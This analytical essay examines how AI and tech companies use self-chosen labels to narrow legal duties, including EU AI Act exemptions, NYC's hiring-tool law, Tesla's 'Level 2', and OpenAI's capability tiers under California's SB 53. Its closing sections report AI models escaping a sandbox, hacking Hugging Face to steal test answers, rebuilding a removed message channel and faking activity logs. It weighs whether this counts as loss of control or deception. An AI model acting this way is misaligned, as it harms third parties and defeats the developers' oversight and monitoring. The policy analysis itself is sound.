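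The delay also gives providers a way to avoid the duties without using a label. If a provider puts a system on the market before the start date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless the tool is intended for public authorities, which must have compliant systems by August 2030. Launching early is lawful, and many companies would launch in 2027 anyway. But software changes constantly, so providers will have to decide whether each update is "significant", and they have an incentive to classify updates as minor.

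Nobody can yet measure how providers use the exemption. The best available evidence concerns how hard it is to classify systems. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the Act as then proposed. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't decide on the other 40%. The Act has changed since then and the guidelines should settle some of those cases, but honest disagreement will probably be common.

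### "Not an automated employment decision tool" in New York City

New York City has more experience with companies that classify their own software. It has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

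These requirements don't apply if an employer's software falls outside the law's definition, and the employer is the first to decide whether it does. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

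Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to an algorithm's score and 30% each to an interview and a written test. The algorithm counts as an automated employment decision tool. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the algorithm, 34% for the interview and 33% for the test, the algorithm no longer counts as one, although many of the same people would get the job. Few employers use explicit weights. A recruiter who glances at a score before reading each CV would struggle to say how much the score mattered, and nobody outside the company could work it out.

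For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, 155 student investigators took the position of job applicants and checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 13 transparency notices and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit might not use hiring software, might use it in a way that falls outside the definition, or might be in breach, and outsiders can't tell which from the company's website. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit can't show that an employer has failed to comply. The investigators might also have missed a posted audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use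 these documents.

The published audits report an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8, and suggested that employers' discretion may explain this.

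An employer that got a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law didn't cover it and publish nothing. Either choice would leave mostly good results in public view. But most of the tools may really score above 0.8, or employers with well-tested tools may have published sooner. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the unpublished audits, including when each employer commissioned one and when it decided that the law didn't apply. If an employer decided this a week after receiving a ratio of 0.6, for example, the timing would suggest that the result influenced the decision.

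The city could investigate further than the students, but mostly didn't. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate.

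The true number could be lower than 17, because the auditors identified only potential violations. The gap still suggests that the city was missing cases a more careful reviewer could have flagged. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Such employers are harder to catch than those that post a flawed audit, which officials can at least criticise. DCI Consulting reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

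The two studies show that a definition based on how much a person relies on software is very hard to enforce from outside. Neither shows that employers chose the label in bad faith, and the city's definition may be so narrow that many of them are right. Illinois instead amended its Human Rights Act to require notice of AI use and prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions, with effect from January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Under a ban on discrimination, an employer gains less by arguing that its software had only a minor role.

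### "Level 2" driver assistance in California

Carmakers label their automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver can stop watching until an alert to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the car doesn't need a driver as a backup, though a Level 4 car drives itself only in certain conditions.

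California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applies its autonomous vehicle rules to systems at Level 3 and above. A company that tests such a car on public roads needs a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. It must report collisions within 10 days and publish a yearly account of how often its cars left autonomous mode. A company with a Level 2 system has none of these duties, even if thousands of customers are trying out new software on public roads.

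The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do. According to SAE's standard, no set of tests can conclusively establish that level. Two cars could therefore drive the same route equally well but have different levels because one company expects the driver to supervise and the other doesn't. As with "intended purpose" in EU law, the company's intention is part of the definition, so an engineer can't refute the label just by testing the car.

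Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software for city streets in October 2020. In letters to the DMV that winter, later obtained and published by the legal transparency site PlainSite, a Tesla lawyer classified the software as Level 2 and expected the final version to stay at Level 2. Meanwhile, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was publicly predicting that its cars would soon drive themselves more reliably than people. According to a DMV note of a call in March 2021, Tesla's director of Autopilot software said one of Musk's tweets on the subject didn't match "engineering reality".

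Tesla had a good case for the "Level 2" label. Its letters listed situations that the software might not handle, including emergency vehicles, construction zones, debris and bad weather, so the driver had to supervise. California's law also excludes driver-assistance systems that can't drive without a person's active control or monitoring. If the engineers were right about these limits, the label was accurate and Musk's predictions were wrong.

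Critics replied that the level should depend on what Tesla was trying to build. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a prototype self-driving car doesn't drop to Level 2 just because someone supervises it during testing. On that view, Tesla's customers were untrained test drivers. The correct level depends on whether Tesla's product was a finished driver aid or an unfinished autonomous car, and Tesla's lawyers and chief executive gave different answers to that question.

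The DMV had already rejected a similar argument from another company. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving test cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars needed constant monitoring and were no more autonomous than a Tesla. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber obtained a permit a few months later. Uber was openly developing a driverless taxi, while Tesla was selling a supervised feature to the public. That is a real difference, but it meant that Tesla could let ordinary customers use its feature without the permit Uber needed for cars driven by its own trained staff.

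In January 2022 the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering whether Tesla's software belonged under the autonomous vehicle rules. But the case it brought that July accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and claims such as one that the car could make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Tesla responded that it told drivers to stay attentive and that the DMV had known about the names for years. Before the case was decided, California lawmakers passed a law, in force since 2023, that bans carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a partly automated car in a way that would make a reasonable person think it was autonomous.

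An administrative law judge found Tesla's marketing misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, so it would not suspend the licences.

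The case left the Level 2 label in place. Tesla described its software modestly to the regulator and ambitiously to customers, and the state found fault with the description given to customers. Tesla is therefore a weak example of a company using a false label to escape a duty, but the case shows clearly why officials should read a company's advertising. Under the EU's draft guidelines, advertising that promotes a high-risk use can change a product's legal class. In California, Tesla's advertising led to a separate case but did not trigger the testing rules.

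Federal regulators reduced what Tesla could gain from the Level 2 label. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, as well as those involving more automated cars. The reporting conditions differ, but a carmaker can't avoid reporting altogether by labelling its system Level 2.

### "Open source" models

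The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties. A developer of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to companies that build on the model. Neither duty applies if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

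Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to get separate permission.

Meta has described its Llama models as open source, but the Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. That condition affects very few companies, but on the Commission's reading it is enough to disqualify the model from the open-source exemption. Meta can reasonably reply that almost anyone can download and adapt Llama for free, which is what many developers mean by "open". The licence is public, so the dispute is more about the meaning of the word than about the facts.

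*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) examines more than 45 text and image systems whose developers called them open. It rates each on 14 features, including its training data, code, documentation and licence. Many were "open weight" at best, meaning that people could download the model but couldn't find out what data it was trained on. The paper describes the use of "open" for such systems as "open-washing" and argues that many providers withhold details of their data to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny.

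The study's evidence on what developers withheld is stronger than its evidence on why. A developer might keep its training data secret to avoid copyright claims, to protect an advantage over competitors, or because it has no right to redistribute the data. Most of the releases also came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, although developers could anticipate them. For many of these companies, a good reputation among programmers was probably a more immediate reason to use the term.

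A model can fail the researchers' test and still qualify for the legal exemption, because the Act doesn't require an exempt developer to release its training data. A small model with downloadable weights, a permissive licence and a description of its architecture could qualify despite doing badly on several of the 14 features. A critic who wants to show mislabelling under the Act should start with the licence.

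The exemption alone seems unlikely to cause much strategic behaviour, because a company that published its weights just to avoid some paperwork would be giving competitors something valuable. A company that already wants to publish its weights could more plausibly leave a restriction out of its licence to qualify, which would be lawful and is roughly what the exemption is meant to encourage.

### "Preview" and "not a frontier model"

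In spring 2025, two developers used labels to explain why they hadn't published safety documents. No US law then required the documents, so both cases were about voluntary promises. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul they promised to be open about how they managed serious risks.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, while the model was still labelled a preview. Outside experts complained that the card contained little detail. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter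 accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was meeting them.

A developer may have an innocent reason to wait, since changes to an experimental model before its final release could make an early report out of date. But Google had quickly opened the model to ordinary users, including people who didn't pay. If the model could have helped someone do serious harm, calling it "experimental" wouldn't have reduced the risk. The label would have been more convincing if Google had limited access to a small group of testers.

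OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wouldn't get its own system card (OpenAI's name for a safety report) because it was "not a frontier model". When the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems said the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was less intelligent than OpenAI's o3.

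This use of "frontier" was defensible. The White House commitments covered models more powerful than anything already released, and GPT-4.1 was mainly a cheaper and better model for programming. But the timing was awkward, because OpenAI didn't release o3 until two days after GPT-4.1. A definition based on the best existing model also lets a developer make a strong model "not frontier" by releasing a stronger one first. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI chose its release order for this reason, and it gave its explanation openly, where critics could dispute it.

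SB 53 has since replaced both labels with legal definitions in California. Its compute threshold applies regardless of how a model compares with others. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and the definition doesn't mention "experimental" or "preview" releases. If Google released a frontier model to the public today the way it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the report would be due by the day of release.

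SB 53 might not have changed the outcome for GPT-4.1. OpenAI never published the model's training compute, and if the total was below 10^26, the company would owe no transparency report for it. The statement "not a frontier model" would then be a factual claim about a number. That would be better than an argument about relative intelligence, but outsiders still couldn't check the number.

SB 53 also leaves a smaller gap for previews. Giving a model to a third party doesn't count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The exception is sensible because otherwise a developer would have to publish a report before outside safety testers could examine the model. A developer could misuse it by inviting thousands of customers to an "evaluation programme" in which they mostly did their normal work. An official could test that claim by checking whether the customers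 paid, whether they had to send back results, and whether the developer used those results to change the model.

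## Danger levels in developers' own safety frameworks

The largest AI developers also label their models by how much harm the models could do. Each developer publishes a safety framework that sets out levels of dangerous capability, called capability tiers, and the precautions it will take at each one. Companies began doing this voluntarily in 2023. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework, follow it and make no materially false or misleading statements about complying with it. Under the law, each company sets its own danger thresholds and must describe in its framework how it does so. The same company therefore defines the tiers, decides whether a model has reached one and pays for the precautions.

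Placing a model in a high tier can cost a developer far more than reporting an incident. Suppose the top tier would delay a major release at a cost of $200 million, while being caught using a milder label would cost $21 million, as in the earlier incident example. The milder label would then be cheaper even if the developer were certain to be caught. If the developer chooses the stricter tier anyway, it must have a reason other than the law, such as its own fear of an accident.

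### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2026 disputes were about cybersecurity. In the table, a "hardened" target is one its owner has strengthened against attack, a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions.

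| Tier | What the model can do | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use; help with cyberdefence |
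| Critical | Zero-day test: without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. Or novel-attack test: devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset scores. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results alongside other evidence and makes a "holistic judgment". The company's leadership then makes the final decision. The framework puts no numbers on words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel".

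On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53. The top cyber tier repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of Critical almost word for word but leaves out the promise to halt development. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

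Since then, breaking the promise to halt probably wouldn't by itself have violated SB 53's duty to follow the official framework. The company could still break the law by making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Having two documents is defensible, because a company might promise less if every voluntary promise became legally binding. The official framework is also broader in one respect, because it adopts SB 53's lower bar for catastrophic harm, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

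Anthropic had already divided its promises in a similar way. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, criticises the legal document for defining risk tiers without attaching binding precautions to them.

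### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards against misalignment that the High tier requires, and argued that this violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the company was "confident" it had complied with the law.

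OpenAI had given the same explanation on the day of release. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

Those words appear in the *Preparedness Framework* in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because a company might not need to guard against a danger that can't arise without autonomy. The framework's table of research topics is ambiguous too. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model reaches High in any category, which could apply to every High model or only to autonomous ones.

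The critics have a better argument in another passage of the framework, which lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to present a model's lack of autonomy as evidence in an internal safeguards report, rather than skip the report because of it. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report.

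The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on benchmarks of autonomous work. According to the system card, a US government testing centre found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This is some evidence of long-range autonomy, but OpenAI's definition requires the model to be able to carry out something like a full cyberattack by itself, including deceiving people where necessary.

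OpenAI handled uncertainty differently in its two decisions. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that capability. It couldn't firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it treated a lack of evidence as enough to avoid the duty to provide safeguards that it didn't have ready.

The critics seem to have the better reading of the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. Still, this isn't a clear case of mislabelling, since OpenAI chose the stricter cyber tier and published its interpretation where anyone could challenge it. If a court agreed with the critics, OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failure to follow the framework.

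California's Attorney General could bring such a case. In February the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

### Whether the Hugging Face models were "Critical"

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models appeared to meet the definition of Critical, the top tier. If Calvin and Johnston were right, OpenAI should have halted development until it had specified stronger safeguards.

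The breach is weak evidence that the models meet the zero-day test. They exploited at least one previously unknown flaw, and Johnston spoke of several, but the test requires exploits of every severity level in many critical systems. Johnston acknowledged that the definition might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

The novel-attack test fits the breach better. According to Johnston, the models worked independently over a weekend and tried several ways in. Their goal was to do well on a test, so they apparently planned the attack themselves. The *Preparedness Framework* also lists the use of new zero-days as an example of a novel operation. It's unclear whether the targets were "hardened". The word should mean more than the High tier's "reasonably hardened", but OpenAI doesn't explain how much more. A successful break-in doesn't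 show how strong the defences were, so competent experts could disagree about the label.

OpenAI didn't tell Nolan which tier the models belonged to. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High. It did not name the unreleased model from the breach, which was the stronger candidate for Critical.

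Later test results support Sol's High rating. Sol solved one of 22 challenges that OpenAI built around software like that used in its internal systems, while Astra, which OpenAI later rated Critical, solved ten. These results don't prove that the High rating was correct, because OpenAI treats test scores as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and Sol had already taken part in a real break-in.

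Johnston also returned to the February dispute, asking where the safeguards against misalignment were, since models that had worked independently for days seemed to have the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring before the breach hadn't covered every training run and use of models with tools. OpenAI could still argue that a test isn't "large-scale internal deployment", the phrase that triggers the duty. California's statement that the breach fell below the reporting threshold settles neither question, because it concerned a different label.

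### Astra, the first model OpenAI called Critical

The 7 August statement was mainly about Astra, which was then unreleased and had played no part in the breach. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Some reports overstated this. On 25 August, for example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that Astra had hit the critical threshold. OpenAI did not formally assign the Critical tier until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later.

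OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the evidence. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a widely used web browser, although that version lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took no more than 12 hours to find a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

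OpenAI could have defended a High rating, because one browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside security company, also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. OpenAI chose the stricter label anyway, which is good evidence that developers don't always pick the mildest tier they can defend.

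It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. After the Hugging Face breach, the company paused some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and stopped Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical. In the post announcing the rating, OpenAI also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

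OpenAI therefore never publicly rated Astra as Critical while it considered its safeguards inadequate. The innocent explanation is that the tests took several weeks and the company strengthened its safeguards without waiting for the results. The framework's promise to halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" suitable standards, even if it hasn't fully implemented them. A critic could reply that in February OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that tier out. If it had applied the same approach to Astra on 7 August, the duty to halt would have started 25 days before the formal rating.

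However, OpenAI reported that the precautions substantially delayed its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it was checking. A company that only wanted to look careful could probably have done so with less delay and computing power.

### Stricter labels as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It designed this level for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it hadn't established that it did.

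OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. The model was the first to pass all three of the company's tests for High. In one of them, it passed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI regarded passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, because they lacked well-defended targets. Irregular also found that the model solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks. A developer that wanted to choose the lower tier could have used these limitations to justify it.

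A precautionary label is less of a burden when the developer already has the safeguards. For example, OpenAI had treated earlier GPT-5 models as High in biology, so giving GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating mostly meant keeping protections already in use. The label may also help with marketing, since it suggests the model is unusually capable. These cases are better evidence of how developers apply tiers with manageable duties than of how they would apply a tier that would stop development.

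Under the original version of Anthropic's policy, a model crossing certain thresholds could have forced the company to slow down while competitors kept going. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", in a passage quoted by Gallagher. He didn't believe that the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account is valuable because companies seldom discuss this pressure publicly, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic mislabelled a model.

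Anthropic removed much of that pressure in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the central promise to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety requirements. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The weaker commitment gives Anthropic less reason to understate a model's capabilities, but outsiders can also be less sure that a high rating will change what the company does.

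### Changing the framework instead of the label

A developer that doesn't want to apply a tier's duties can rewrite the tier or the duties. OpenAI's first framework, published as a beta version in December 2023, scored models after taking safeguards into account. OpenAI could release a model only if its score was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels and rates a model's capability separately from its safeguards, which is how OpenAI could rate Astra Critical and still sell it. The old rules might also have allowed the release, but only if OpenAI had scored Astra, with its safeguards, as medium.

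The separation lets outsiders see how capable OpenAI thinks the model is without having to accept its view of the safeguards. OpenAI also narrowed the framework in 2025 by removing persuasion, explaining that the risks didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

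OpenAI had also promised more detail about the top tier, and in 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it first suspected that Astra might be Critical, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The formal rating on 1 September used the 2025 definition, so OpenAI didn't rewrite the threshold to keep Astra below it. However, it was deciding what the tier required while developing a model that might already have reached it.

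Developers can also interpret a rule narrowly without changing its text. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. One score just under the limit isn't enough to show bunching, since xAI may simply have made the model more honest, which was the purpose of the limit.

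Google's case depended on what counted as a new model. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think was already using the new model, though the timing doesn't prove it.

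SB 53 requires a large frontier developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This prevents a company from quietly weakening a published promise, and it gives researchers a date to compare with the company's model releases. But the state doesn't have to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The 30-day window also means a company could change a tier on 1 September, release a model on 3 September and explain the change at the end of the month.

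The duty also applies only to material changes to the legal framework. A developer that describes a change as a clarification, as OpenAI did in February, could argue that it hasn't modified anything. OpenAI could probably remove the promise to halt from its *Preparedness Framework* without giving the justification the state requires, because that promise isn't in its legal framework.

A developer can even keep a danger level's definition but change the tests for it. While assessing Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and added three new ones. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four remaining tests. OpenAI called these pass marks preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so they leave plenty of room for judgment.

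In this case, the change of tests didn't determine the tier. OpenAI also published Astra's results on the two retired tests, where it scored 0% (pass mark 30%) and about 11% (pass mark 90%). On the test that OpenAI kept, it scored 0.528 (pass mark 0.600). Publishing old and new results together is an easy way for a developer to show that it didn't change a test to get a milder label.

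## Which AI incidents the law requires developers to report

Developers write their own capability tiers, which describe what a model could do. Incident labels describe what a model did, and legislatures defined which incidents must be reported, so a developer that dislikes a definition has to argue about what it means. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was the first prominent test of these definitions. California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the breach to the state. OpenAI told EU officials about it, and legal writers disagree about whether it had to.

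### The breach

The models that broke into Hugging Face started in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, where OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Staff had turned off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the models seem to have escaped and attacked without a person telling them to.

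Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own test, and disclosed the connection on 21 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the models had taken more than 17,000 automated actions and used stolen credentials. It was still unclear whether they had taken Hugging Face customers' data.

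Two facts that came out in August matter for the legal definitions. OpenAI staff told a security conference that copies of the models had shared their progress on an improvised message board. When OpenAI removed the board, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, according to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

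### California's three harm categories

SB 53 lists four categories of critical safety incident, all involving frontier models. OpenAI named two models, and Arnold and Llerena treat both as frontier models, so the argument has been about what kind of event the breach was. Three of the four categories require actual harm.

The weight-theft category clearly doesn't fit, because in the public accounts models broke into another company, but nobody stole OpenAI's weights and nobody was hurt.

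The loss-of-control category comes much closer to covering this incident. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but most people would apply the term to models that leave their sandbox, attack a third party and rebuild a channel that their developer has just removed. However, the category also requires a death or bodily injury, so OpenAI doesn't need to argue that it regained control once it understood what was happening. Lawmakers amended the bill to add this requirement to both the weight-theft and loss-of-control categories, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it didn't owe the state a report.

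The remaining harm category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), combines a type of conduct with a scale of harm. A frontier model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
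- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The breach matches the second and third items almost word for word, but it falls far short of the required scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Property includes intangible property, so damaged software or stolen data could count towards the $1 billion, but Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. If the breach cost Hugging Face a hypothetical $20 million, that would be 2% of the threshold. A hundred such breaches would cost $2 billion and still not qualify, because the harm has to come from a single incident.

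### The deception category

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. An incident falls into this category only if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and catastrophic risk materially increases.

In July, Arnold and Llerena weren't sure whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they might have used every available means of solving the task without hiding anything. Deceiving Hugging Face isn't enough to meet the legal threshold, so the use of stolen credentials against that company doesn't settle the question.

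METR's finding strengthens the case for deception, since faking an activity log is an obvious deceptive technique and developers use such logs to monitor their models. Küsters gives some evidence against deception. By OpenAI's account, concealment wasn't the main problem, and parts of the models' recorded reasoning seem to show awareness that their actions were illegitimate. But a model can be open in one place and deceptive in another, and SB 53 doesn't require the whole attack to depend on deception. The deception condition is probably met if the agents faked the logs to mislead OpenAI, but it may not be if the false entries were a by-product of something else.

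The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. A developer would still have to report an evaluation of loss of control that led to someone's injury. News reports have tended to overstate the exception. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

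OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, didn't plan for an attack on a real company. They therefore think the breach arguably falls outside the exception. OpenAI could argue that by testing hacking with the safety filters off, it invited its models to get around whatever controls they met. That argument is weaker for the faked logs, since a developer can measure hacking skill without encouraging its models to falsify records.

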